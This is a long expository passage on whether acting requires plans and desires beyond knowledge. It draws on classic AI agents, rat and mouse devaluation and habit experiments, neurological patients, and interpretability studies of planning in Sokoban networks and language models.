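These examples do not all support the same conclusion. Kirsh imagines hearing that a friend has broken his legs, and then recognising him from a distance because he is on crutches. That takes memory and a concept of the friend, but not a plan. A rat that chose its turns one at a time in Tolman and Honzik's maze would also need memory to know which junction it had reached, because it cannot see the whole maze the way Pengi sees its whole board.

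The tea tray makes a better case for planning, because an early choice can ruin a later one before the problem is visible. Agre recognises a version of this problem. He compares Pengi's method to Newell and Simon's means-ends analysis, but Pengi reduces the differences by acting in the world. Some actions, such as cracking eggs, cannot be undone, whereas a program that searches in simulation can abandon a bad idea without consequence.

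Chapman writes that many tasks require people to make and use plans, and Kirsh does not think that anyone plans how to stir tea, so neither side holds the extreme view that its opponents attack. They disagree mainly about familiar tasks in which early steps limit later ones, which make up much of ordinary life. Agre's account fits well for someone who makes tea for the same four people every afternoon. She can probably put out what she always puts out, look at the tray and move a plate if it sticks out. Kirsh's account fits better if she has to cook for twelve people with one oven, because she cannot work out when to start the three-hour meat and the one-hour pie just by looking at the kitchen.

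Pengi's best trick falls between these cases. The first kick is useful only because of the second, so seeing its value takes some look-ahead. Pengi can do this because its builders foresaw the arrangement of cubes and wired in a way to detect it. Kirsh argues similarly that Brooks's robots would need a vast number of prepared responses to handle failures flexibly without concepts, and that these would come from a designer who used concepts and then "compiled his answer".

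### The designer's goals and the machine's

This might suggest that the goal belonged to Agre and Chapman rather than to Pengi. Agre says that Pengi does not understand what it is doing, but that conventional planners are no better in this respect, because programmers give them their methods for breaking down goals and predicting the effects of actions.

A goal's origin is a poor test of whether the goal belongs to the system. Evolution gave rats their interest in food, but people still think of a hungry rat as having its own goal. A better test is what outcome the behaviour is organised around now. By that test, killing bees is one of Pengi's goals, because Pengi goes after a bee, changes its approach when the cubes move, and often returns to the attack after an interruption.

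Winning the game is more doubtful as a goal of Pengi's, although Agre and Chapman list it among those that its activity is directed towards. If the rules changed so that killing a bee lost the game, Pengi would go on killing bees, because nothing in its circuits connects dead bees with winning and it couldn't learn that the connection had changed. In the animal psychologist's terms, its attacks, however clever, would be a habit with respect to winning, and only its builders would have winning as a goal.

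Shakey's goals also came from people, but its programs stored them as separate statements. Someone could make Shakey push a different box by giving it a new goal, without changing anything else. By contrast, they would have to rewire Pengi to make it herd the bees into a corner instead of killing them.

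## Evidence from animals and patients on the step from knowing to doing

Animal psychologists can find out whether a hungry rat is more like Shakey or Pengi by changing how much the rat values an outcome, keeping the rest of its situation the same, and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

### Spoiling the reward

Bouton (2021) explains the standard procedure, outcome devaluation, in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, gives the rat some pellets and injects it with lithium chloride. The injection makes the rat sick, so it comes to dislike the pellets. A control rat gets the same pellets and injections, but on separate days, and still likes the pellets. Finally, both rats can press the lever again, but pressing no longer produces anything.

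Withholding the pellets during the test matters because a rat that still received them could press the lever, get something nasty and gradually learn to press less. Without pellets, the rat can press less than the control rat only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that the pellets are now bad. Moderately trained rats do press less, so their pressing is goal-directed in the laboratory sense.

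This result is a serious problem for Guthrie's view that a rat learns only to make a movement in a situation, because the lever looks the same as before and no press has ever made the rat sick. It fits the Humean theory well, since the rat still has the same information about the lever and has only lost its liking for the pellets.

### Two ways to value a lever

Researchers who study learning by reward distinguish two ways an animal or a program could judge the value of pressing a lever. In model-free control, the learner stores a single number for pressing and adjusts it after each press. In model-based control, the learner stores what pressing produces and how much that product is worth, then calculates the value of pressing when it has to choose.

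A common model-free rule is

new value = old value + *α* × (reward − old value)

where *α* sets how far each press moves the number. Suppose that food is worth 10, *α* is 0.5, and the value of pressing starts at 0. After one rewarded press the value is 5, after two it is 7.5, and with more presses it gets as close to 10 as makes no difference. The model-based method multiplies the probability that pressing gives food, here 1, by the worth of the food. This is the expected-utility formula with a single outcome.

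| Stage | Stored value (model-free) | Recomputed value (model-based) |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 10 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Food spoiled, lever not yet back | 10 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| After one press that gives nothing | 5 | 0 |

The stored value stays at 10 after the food is spoiled, because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. The value falls once the test begins, but it would fall just as fast in a rat that still liked the food. So a model-free rat would press as much as its control, and only a model-based rat would press less from the start.

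*Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making* notes that model-free choice is quicker but more rigid. Model-free choice also complicates the idea that action needs a desire. The stored value of 10 favours pressing and makes the animal press, but it is not a desire for food because it contains no information about what pressing is for.

Model-based control is closer to what people usually mean by acting for a reason. It still doesn't require an explicit plan, since a rat in a maze, for example, could recompute the value of each option at every junction.

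### From action to habit

After a lot of training, rats often fail the devaluation test. Pressing has become a habit, and they keep doing it at the same rate for food they would refuse if someone offered it.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) produced this change in mice whose heads they held still, so that later studies can follow the same brain cells throughout training. The mice pressed a lever for a diluted chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same early training, one group spent two days and the other seven on a schedule that rewarded presses at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds.

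The researchers let the mice drink their fill instead of making them sick. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had been earning. Before another, it had the other flavour, to control for the effect of being full. Each test lasted ten minutes, with no drinks. A mouse's score was its presses after the earned flavour divided by its total presses in both tests. A mouse that pressed 20 times after the earned flavour and 60 times after the other would score 0.25. If the choice of flavour made no difference to its pressing, it would score 0.5.

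In a study of 27 mice, those trained for two days pressed much less when they had already drunk their fill of the flavour they were working for. Those trained for seven days showed no significant difference. The researchers then gave the mice a free drink every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the wait. The less trained mice cut down on pressing, while the overtrained mice kept pressing and got fewer drinks.

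A second experiment, with 39 mice, makes it unlikely that the overtrained mice had forgotten what the lever produced. When Manusky and colleagues temporarily silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, overtrained mice again pressed less for a flavour they had just had their fill of. Silencing this region could not have taught them what the lever produced, so they must still have had that knowledge, along with an up-to-date value for the drink, but neither had been guiding their pressing.

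So an animal can have the relevant belief and desire and still do something else, because a different process controls the movement. This fits Douskos's point about the driver who turns towards her office on the way to see a friend.

Repetition alone doesn't explain when habits form. In ordinary lever-pressing experiments, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form one. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press only during a 30-second tone, and only about half of the tones brought a pellet. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once they disliked the pellets. When every tone brought at least one pellet, rats did form a habit.

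Bouton argues that animals stop attending to what they are doing once they can predict the reward. This may be right, but it does not explain every case. When the signal to press was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was certain. Bouton also reports that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make habitual pressing goal-directed again. Like the result with silenced brain regions, this suggests that habit suppresses an animal's knowledge of outcomes without erasing it.

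People have similar habits. In 2011 the psychologists David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema ate less of the stale popcorn than the fresh. Those who usually did ate about the same amount of each, although they disliked the stale popcorn as much as the others did. In some ways this is more striking than the result with rats, because the people were tasting the popcorn as they ate, while the rats got no pellets during the test.

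In a meeting room, where people don't normally eat popcorn, those with the same cinema habit ate less of it when it was stale. They also ate less stale popcorn in the cinema when they had to use the hand they didn't usually eat with. Changing hands probably interrupted the automatic movement and gave them a chance to act on their dislike. A Humean could reply that the regulars must have wanted to eat something, but it would be odd if changing hands removed a desire for stale popcorn.

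Researchers have struggled to create habits like this in human volunteers simply by overtraining them. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018. The cinema-goers had built up their habits over years before they were studied, so their behaviour shows that people can act out of habit against their current preferences, but it gives little evidence of how much practice that takes.

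### Finding out what hunger does to food

The devaluation test changes the value of a food by giving the animal an aversion to it. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that changing a rat's hunger, which seems a simpler way to change the food's value, often does not affect its lever pressing, at least until the rat has eaten the food at its new level of hunger.

*Animal emotion* describes one of these experiments, which Balleine published in 1992. He trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a new food. Then he made some of them hungry and tested them all with a lever that no longer delivered food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Another group had eaten the new food while hungry, away from the lever, and these rats pressed more when they were hungry in the test.

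The same thing happens when rats go from hungry to well fed. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that rats that learned to press while hungry did not press detectably less after eating freely, unless they had already eaten the pellets when well fed. The size of this effect depended on how much training they had received.

Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, report a version with two actions. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for dry pellets and the other for sugar water. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats favoured the action that had produced sugar water only if they had first had a chance to drink it while thirsty.

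Psychologists call this incentive learning. In the worked example, suppose a hungry rat has learned to value a pellet at 10, and a pellet would be worth only 3 to it after a large meal. When the rat returns to the lever after such a meal, it still multiplies by 10. It has to eat a pellet while full before it multiplies by 3. The rat uses model-based control throughout, but until then one number in its calculation is out of date.

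Burton and Balleine think that eating produces an emotional response, that hunger changes this response, and that the response gives the food its value for later choices. On their account, a rat that learns that food is good when it is hungry is learning how much to favour an outcome. Humeans call a state that makes an animal favour an outcome a desire, even if the animal acquired it by experience. Someone who thinks knowledge is enough for action might argue that the rat's apparent desire is only more knowledge, because the rat had to learn it, but this explanation counts against that argument.

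Incentive learning makes Spence and Lippitt's experiment look puzzling. Their rats had learned the maze when neither hungry nor thirsty, yet when hungry they headed for the food on the first test run. But they had probably eaten when hungry and drunk when thirsty before they saw the maze, so they could already have learned what food and water were worth in each state. Very young rats may lack this experience. Burton and Balleine cite a study in which hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had eaten while hungry before, and the same was true of thirsty pups and water.

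Another possibility is that running towards food is a different kind of behaviour from pressing a lever to get it. A cue that has regularly come before food can make an animal approach even if it hasn't learned that approaching produces anything. Burton and Balleine say that hunger affects such responses directly. It also affects habits directly, even though habits don't depend on the value of their particular outcomes.

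*Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* compares the lever-pressing studies with an experiment on salt. Rats learned that one lever signalled a squirt of extremely salty water into the mouth, and they kept away from it. When the researchers made them short of salt, they went to the lever eagerly, although they had never tasted salt while they needed it. The rats did not have to press anything to get the salty water, so the lever was only a signal. The contrast suggests that bodily needs affect behaviour by at least two routes, and that the word "desire" covers both.

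### Mice without dopamine

In the experiments so far, a rat that valued the food and knew how to get it generally went and got it, unless a habit interfered. Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, studied mice in which the step from knowing to acting failed. A genetic alteration prevented these mice from making dopamine, a chemical many brain cells use to signal to one another.

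Such mice hardly move, and they starve to death even with tasty food in front of them. Researchers keep them alive with daily injections of L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine and which lets them move and eat for a few hours. It is difficult to test whether the mice can learn without dopamine, because a mouse that sits still doesn't show what it knows. Robinson's team therefore gave them caffeine, which gets them moving and eating without restoring their dopamine.

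The researchers put the mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006), a later paper from the same laboratory, describes the results. On caffeine, the mice chose an arm at random. When they chose the arm with the food, they ate all of it, though they took about three times as long to approach it as mice on L-dopa. The researchers then gave the caffeine group L-dopa. From the first day, these mice preferred the arm with the food, so they must have learned where it was while they had no dopamine.

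The effect of L-dopa on the mice resembles latent learning in Tolman and Honzik's rats, except that the rats changed their behaviour only after learning that the box held food. The mice had been finding food in the maze all along, and L-dopa changed whether they used what they knew without giving them any new information about the maze.

What the mice lacked had something to do with direction as well as effort. Caffeine made them about as active as L-dopa did, but their knowledge of where the food was had no effect on which way they went through the maze. A simple lack of energy, which is the depressed father's problem on Dancy's account, would not explain this.

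In *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on the experiment, Kent Berridge agreed that the mice could learn about the reward and like it, and that they lacked "wanting". Berridge and Terry Robinson had earlier proposed that dopamine makes a cue attractive, where otherwise it would only be informative. "Wanting" in this sense is narrower than ordinary desire. A mouse that eats every pellet it finds seems to want food in some way, but the prospect of food does not draw it down one arm of the maze.

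The result is strong evidence that an animal can know where food is and like it, yet not seek it. It supports the Humean theory if a desire is a disposition to bring something about, because the mice had little such disposition. If liking the food already counts as desiring it, the mice had a belief and a desire and still did not act on them, as Davidson said could happen. The experiment is not evidence for one description over the other.

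It also doesn't show that the mice lacked a plan. The maze required a single turn, and an injection of L-dopa could hardly have given them a plan to go left. The drug might have restored a general ability to form intentions or carry out plans, but the mice's behaviour can be explained without assuming that.

Knowing and wanting could not be clearly separated in every task. Robinson and colleagues first taught ten dopamine-deficient mice to press levers, with the help of L-dopa. Then they made only one of two levers work and marked it with blinking lights. For 12 days, five of the mice had L-dopa before each session and learned to prefer the working lever. The other five had caffeine and showed no preference. For the next 12 days, all ten had L-dopa. If the caffeine group had already learned which lever worked without showing it, they should have preferred it straight away. Instead they improved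 gradually, though faster than the first group had, so they may have learned something while on caffeine.

One likely reason is that the mice on caffeine wandered about after pressing and found the pellet later, perhaps too late to connect it with the press. If so, a lack of "wanting" can also keep an animal from acquiring knowledge, and experimenters will not always be able to hold knowledge fixed while varying motivation.

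The researchers then used a virus to restore dopamine in other mice, but only in the dorsal striatum. Thirteen of these mice learned the lever task as well as 11 normal mice did. Seven of them also went on to work as hard as normal mice when food required more presses, up to 300 for six pellets.

### Patients who act when told to

Some people with damage to the same part of the brain, or to the structures it connects with, do almost nothing unless someone prompts them, a condition neurologists call auto-activation deficit. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described such patients in the 1980s. One man could stand for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower without starting to mow. When his son told him to move, he moved at once. The patients are not paralysed, and many do well on intelligence tests when an examiner asks the questions.

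In 2008 Liane Schmidt, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues tried to find out which step fails. They tested 13 patients who had this deficit after damage to both sides of the brain, and 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were off their medication. In one task, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, they squeezed to win money. The sum on offer varied, and the harder they squeezed, the more of it they got.

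The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions about as well as those with Parkinson's disease. They also sweated more when more money was at stake, which is the normal response. But unlike the Parkinson's patients, they did not squeeze harder for larger sums, even though they evidently knew how much they could win and were able to squeeze.

This is close to a human version of the result with mice, and it raises the same question about what counts as a desire. If a bodily reaction to money is a sign of wanting it, then wanting it was not enough to make these patients try harder. The comparison with Parkinson's patients also counts against simply equating motivation with dopamine. Parkinson's disease destroys many of the cells that make dopamine, yet those patients still tried harder for more money.

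The man with the lawnmower is a real case like McDowell's example of the woman who sees the light turn green but keeps standing at the kerb. He had apparently gone out to mow, so he may well have had a prior intention to do it. Searle could say that the man lacked the intention in action. That would describe the failure but not explain why a word from his son could give him that intention when his own decision could not.

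The idea that an instruction supplies a plan is much less convincing for squeezing a handgrip than for an errand with several stages, because both handgrip tasks called for the same movement and the patients plainly knew how to make it. The instruction seems to have started the movement or determined its strength, and the prospect of money did neither.

### Knowing the rule and not following it

In the patients Schmidt's team studied, reward no longer influenced action. John Duncan, a psychologist at Cambridge, studied people who had stopped acting on a rule, and called this goal neglect. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1996, pairs of letters and digits flashed up side by side on a screen. Participants had to read out the letters on one side and ignore the other. Towards the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign appeared in the middle. A plus meant they should watch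 the right side from then on, and a minus meant the left.

Some participants ignored the sign and went on reading from the same side, trial after trial, even though they could state the rule correctly when the experimenters asked them afterwards. This neglect was common among patients with damage to the frontal lobes, and among healthy people with low scores on a test of reasoning. It usually stopped once an experimenter had pointed out the mistake often enough.

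Of all these findings, goal neglect looks the most favourable to the view of Miller and his co-authors that an animal needs a Plan as well as an Image, but the rule that participants neglected was itself a small plan. It laid down what to do and when, and the participants knew it and could recite it. They were presumably willing to do as the experimenter asked, and they could easily have read from the other side, yet the rule did not control their behaviour. If they had the plan and did not follow it, they lacked whatever puts a plan into effect. Miller and his co-authors faced the same difficulty with a learned Plan that an organism is not executing.

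Duncan's later work suggests what that part might be. In 2008 he and his colleagues gave some participants extra rules for a second task, then told them they could ignore that task. These people neglected the sign more often than people who had never heard the extra rules, although both groups had the same things to do. Duncan proposes that the parts of a task compete for a place in a limited working description of what to do, and that a rule that loses its place stops affecting behaviour even though the person still remembers it.

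One could call this working description an explicit plan if the brain stores it separately and consults it. The experiment does not show that it does, because a weaker connection between the sign and the shift of attention would produce the same errors without any stored description.

None of these studies on rats, mice or people shows that the missing element was a plan. Most could not have shown it, because a single press, turn or squeeze has no steps for a plan to order. A better test would use a task with several steps and remove the representation of those steps while leaving the subject's knowledge and values intact. That is very hard to do in a living brain, because nobody knows exactly which cells to change.

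## Evidence on plans and goals inside trained networks

Researchers can change any part of an artificial neural network and then restore it, so they can try altering only a plan, which is very hard to do in a living brain. The most informative cases are networks whose builders gave them no planning program like Shakey's. Such a network might have learned a large set of reactions to situations, much like those Agre and Chapman wired into Pengi, or it might have learned to make plans.

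### Reading activations and changing them

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and turns those into further lists, layer by layer, until it produces an output. The numbers are not labeled, so researchers find out whether they carry some piece of information by training a probe, a small separate program that predicts the information from the activations.

A linear probe has a list of weights for each possible answer. For each answer, it multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds up the results, then outputs the answer with the highest total. Suppose a probe for a network's next move takes two activations as input, 3 and 1. If its weights are 2 and 0 for "left" and 0 and 4 for "right", then left scores 6 and right scores 4, so the probe predicts left.

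A probe with many weights might compute the answer on its own, so researchers keep probes small or compare them with probes given only the network's input. A more serious problem is that the network may not use the information the probe finds. Similarly, Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice still knew what the lever produced, and a perfect probe of their brains would have found that knowledge even though it didn't guide their pressing.

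Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model's later outputs can be predictable without being planned. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, but counting in twos takes no planning.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. Researchers can set some activations to zero, replace them with activations from another run (known as patching), or add the weights that a probe uses for a different answer. If the network then behaves as though the different answer were true, it was using the information in those activations. Large changes can disrupt a network in many ways, so good experiments also include random changes of about the same size.

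A probe can help show that a network represents a plan. But a plan is explicit only if the network also uses it, and only an intervention can show that it does.

### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, as an agent that had to reach a goal square on a grid. The model received the whole grid as text and moved one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers made ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each.

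A step counted as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal. The agent got 97% of its steps right on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but it got only 67% of its steps right in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not simply drawn to one side of the grid.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps took it towards the key. When two paths were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

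By the animal psychologist's test, most of this behaviour was goal-directed, since the agent fetched the key far more often when the key was useful. But in the same kind of task, the agent was also drawn to a key that opened nothing, which looks like a habit.

The researchers looked for a map of the grid by recording activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason in words, and training probes to predict what each square contained. A small nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time, and a linear one did much worse. The decoded maps put the agent and the goal in roughly the right place but often marked several neighbouring squares as well. A rough copy of the grid in the activations is not very surprising, since the prompt contained the whole grid.

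Arghal and colleagues also checked the agent's steps against these decoded maps. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. They infer that many of the agent's errors came from a faulty picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. They may be right, but some of the wrong steps could fit the decoded map by chance. In a fairly open grid, two of the four possible steps often lie on a shortest path, so a wrong step has a good chance of being right on a slightly different map. The share was 88% in grids with few walls and only 37% in mazes.

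To look for a plan, they trained another probe to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. They tested it on activations from before the model reasoned and from after it reasoned, just before its first move. The table gives the chance that the probe got every move right up to a given point.

| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Random guessing | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
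| 1 | 25% | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning |
| 6 | 0.02% | 5.0% | lower than before reasoning |
| 7 | 0.006% | 3.8% | lower than before reasoning |

The probe's 7.3% accuracy is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but random guessing is a weak standard because agents often take several steps in the same direction. If two moves in three repeated the previous one, picking a direction at random and predicting it for all five moves would be right about 5% of the time (0.25 × (2/3)⁴). If four moves in five were repeats, it would be right about 10% of the time. The probe's result is therefore much weaker evidence of a stored plan than the comparison with random guessing suggests.

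Reasoning made the next move easier to decode and later moves harder. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning makes the model's activations represent less of the wider surroundings and more of the immediate choice. Alternatively, the model may have written down a route while reasoning and been able to reread it, so its activations no longer had to store it. Chapman's Blockhead similarly got the order of its steps from the stack it was copying.

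Arghal and colleagues also tried patching, which meant replacing activations in the original run with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of action only when they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the action. Patching a single layer at the positions the probes had read had no effect. They accept that they have not established a causal link. Their results show that the model's activations contain a rough map and some information about its next moves, but not that the model uses a plan to choose them.

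### A box-pushing network that makes plans

The causal evidence is much better for networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Kirsh thought this kind of task required planning, because an early mistake can ruin a later step.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards, on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes. The network was "model-free" in that its builders gave it no model of the game and no procedure for searching through possible moves, though it might still learn to do either for itself.

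The network has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 activations for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things from these activations: whether the player would later step onto the square and from which direction, and whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network began with an obvious but blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. The decoded plans became more accurate while the researchers made the player stand still for its first five turns.

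They then changed the network's plans in levels they had built with two routes, a short one that the network normally took and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never", meaning that nothing would go that way, to the squares on the short route. They also added the weights for a direction that would start the player, or a box, on the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

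| Layer changed | Player's route: probe's weights | Player's route: random weights | Box's route: probe's weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, and the network worked out the rest. In their examples, the decoded plan also switched to the long route within a few turns. This suggests that the network was following a new plan, and that the "never" signal, which they repeated at every turn, was not just blocking the short route step by step.

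Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a similar network makes its plans and found that it stores them in particular channels, which are sheets of activations with one number for each square. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. When the researchers wiped what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier turns, the network's solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%.

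The network builds a route by local rules. An arrow on one square produces another on the next square, and the route keeps growing until it reaches a target or an obstacle. An obstacle produces negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Some channels also represent the order of pushes. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one channel stores the second push until the first is over. The network therefore represents which pushes to make and in what order, and it uses these representations to choose its moves. Researchers can identify the channels that hold them. This meets the definition of an explicit plan, although nobody designed the network to have one.

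Taufeeque and colleagues also found that they could control the network better by changing its channels directly than by using probes. For the player's own movements, changing the channels made the network take a different action 53% of the time, compared with 21% when using a probe. They explain that the probes had also picked up activations that merely correlated with the plan. So even a successful probe may be misleading about where a plan is.

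The network does not represent every goal that its behavior suggests. Training penalized it slightly for every step, and it generally takes short routes, but the numbers in its channels do not measure a route's length. It usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Someone who only watched it play would probably have concluded that it aimed to save steps.

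The experiments do not show that all capable networks learn to plan. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, but Bush and colleagues note that Jenner's group did not investigate a wider ability to plan. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network that plays a simple version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network of a different design, but they leave open whether the result holds for agents in general.

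In a follow-up, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether the network formed plans. Without internet access, the agents recovered on average 8.33 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed from the 2025 paper. They did better at finding information with probes than at changing the network's behaviour, and they missed that the network searches from both ends. This is only modest support for the original result, because Chung worked on both studies and the 2025 paper may have been in the training data of the agents' underlying models.

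### Choosing the rhyme first

Language models are a harder case, because they are trained mostly to predict the next piece of text. In 2025, Anthropic investigated how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers initially guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

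*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation. When writing rhyming verse, a model that plans picks the rhyming word in advance and chooses the earlier words in the line to lead up to it, while a model that improvises picks the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line.

Anthropic's researchers used a second network to break the model's activations into millions of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. When they injected a feature for a chosen word into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that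 word 70% of the time. The model also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Hanna and Ameisen use this case to distinguish two parts of planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". They tested models from the Qwen-3 family with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest usually got "an" right, and boosting its features for the planned word improved its answers where it had failed.

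The results for rhymes were more mixed. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, a substantial effect given that they normally rhymed only about 60% of the time. But the rest of the altered line did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The models represented where the line should end but did little to prepare for it, much as Gladwin's Trukese navigator has a destination but no charted course.

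*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probes can badly mislead, because they can detect information that has almost no effect on a model's output. Ma and Rui tested three model families, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the biggest model of each family, a probe could predict a couplet's coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of cases in Google's Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

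Those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. That is compatible with improvising, because the word stays in the text and the model can still use it when producing the rhyme.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four smaller models (up to 2.6 billion parameters) and found no sign of a plan at the line break. Replacing all the activations there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left them alone. Jacopin does not think this refutes Anthropic's result, because his models were much smaller and he found features differently. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026), which requires evidence of both forward and backward planning, reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

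The disagreement is partly about where to look for planning and partly about how much preparation counts as planning. Most of the evidence suggests that larger models plan more, at least within a family, and all of the models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The failures therefore don't show the limits of what current models can do.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning might be slow to appear in models that learn from human text because this training rarely penalizes a lack of foresight. The text supplies the right earlier words even if the model would have chosen badly. When a model instead learns from rewards for its own actions, its earlier choices affect what it can achieve later. This fits the Sokoban network, which could lose a level through one wrong push.

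### Can anyone measure a goal?

Even the best of these experiments found routes and rhymes rather than goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither behaviour nor probing can establish a goal as an objective fact about a system. In their view, a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well someone's model of the system fits the system.

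Rajcic and Søgaard criticise a behavioural definition of goals, under which a mouse has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its moves. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so aimless wandering fits the goal as well as a determined search does. If there is cheese and the mouse runs to it, its goal might be to get that piece, to get any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They think one can keep adding such descriptions indefinitely.

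Looking inside a system does not solve the problem, they argue, because two systems can store the same goal differently. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might head for cheese only because it is searching for something yellow and the yellow things around it are cheese. To support their case, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance.

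That experiment is weaker counterevidence than it appears. Its networks sorted data points into classes, so they were not pursuing outcomes in any ordinary sense, and the probe had to compare the raw weights of many networks. Bush and colleagues instead read the activations of a single network, then tested their reading by changing those activations. If another network stores its plans differently, researchers can study it separately, though Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four further networks that they trained from different starting points.

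The objection about descriptions is stronger, but experiments could answer many of the questions that Rajcic and Søgaard ask about the mouse. An experimenter could paint the cheese blue, put a yellow brick beside it, or feed the mouse before the test. Outcome devaluation uses the same approach. If a rat stops working for a spoiled flavour but keeps working for another, it was not simply seeking food of any kind. No finite series of tests will rule out every description, but the same is true of most scientific hypotheses.

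*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes intervention tests to distinguish a system that only appears to have goals from one that stores and stabilises information about them. An experiment in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) comes close to changing a goal directly. The researchers attached a controller to a network that moved a simulated ant. Whenever they switched on one controller setting, the ant went to the blue area, even from different situations. This shows that the network could organise the ant's movements around an outcome the researchers selected by intervening inside the network, but not that the network already had that outcome as a goal, because the controller supplied it.

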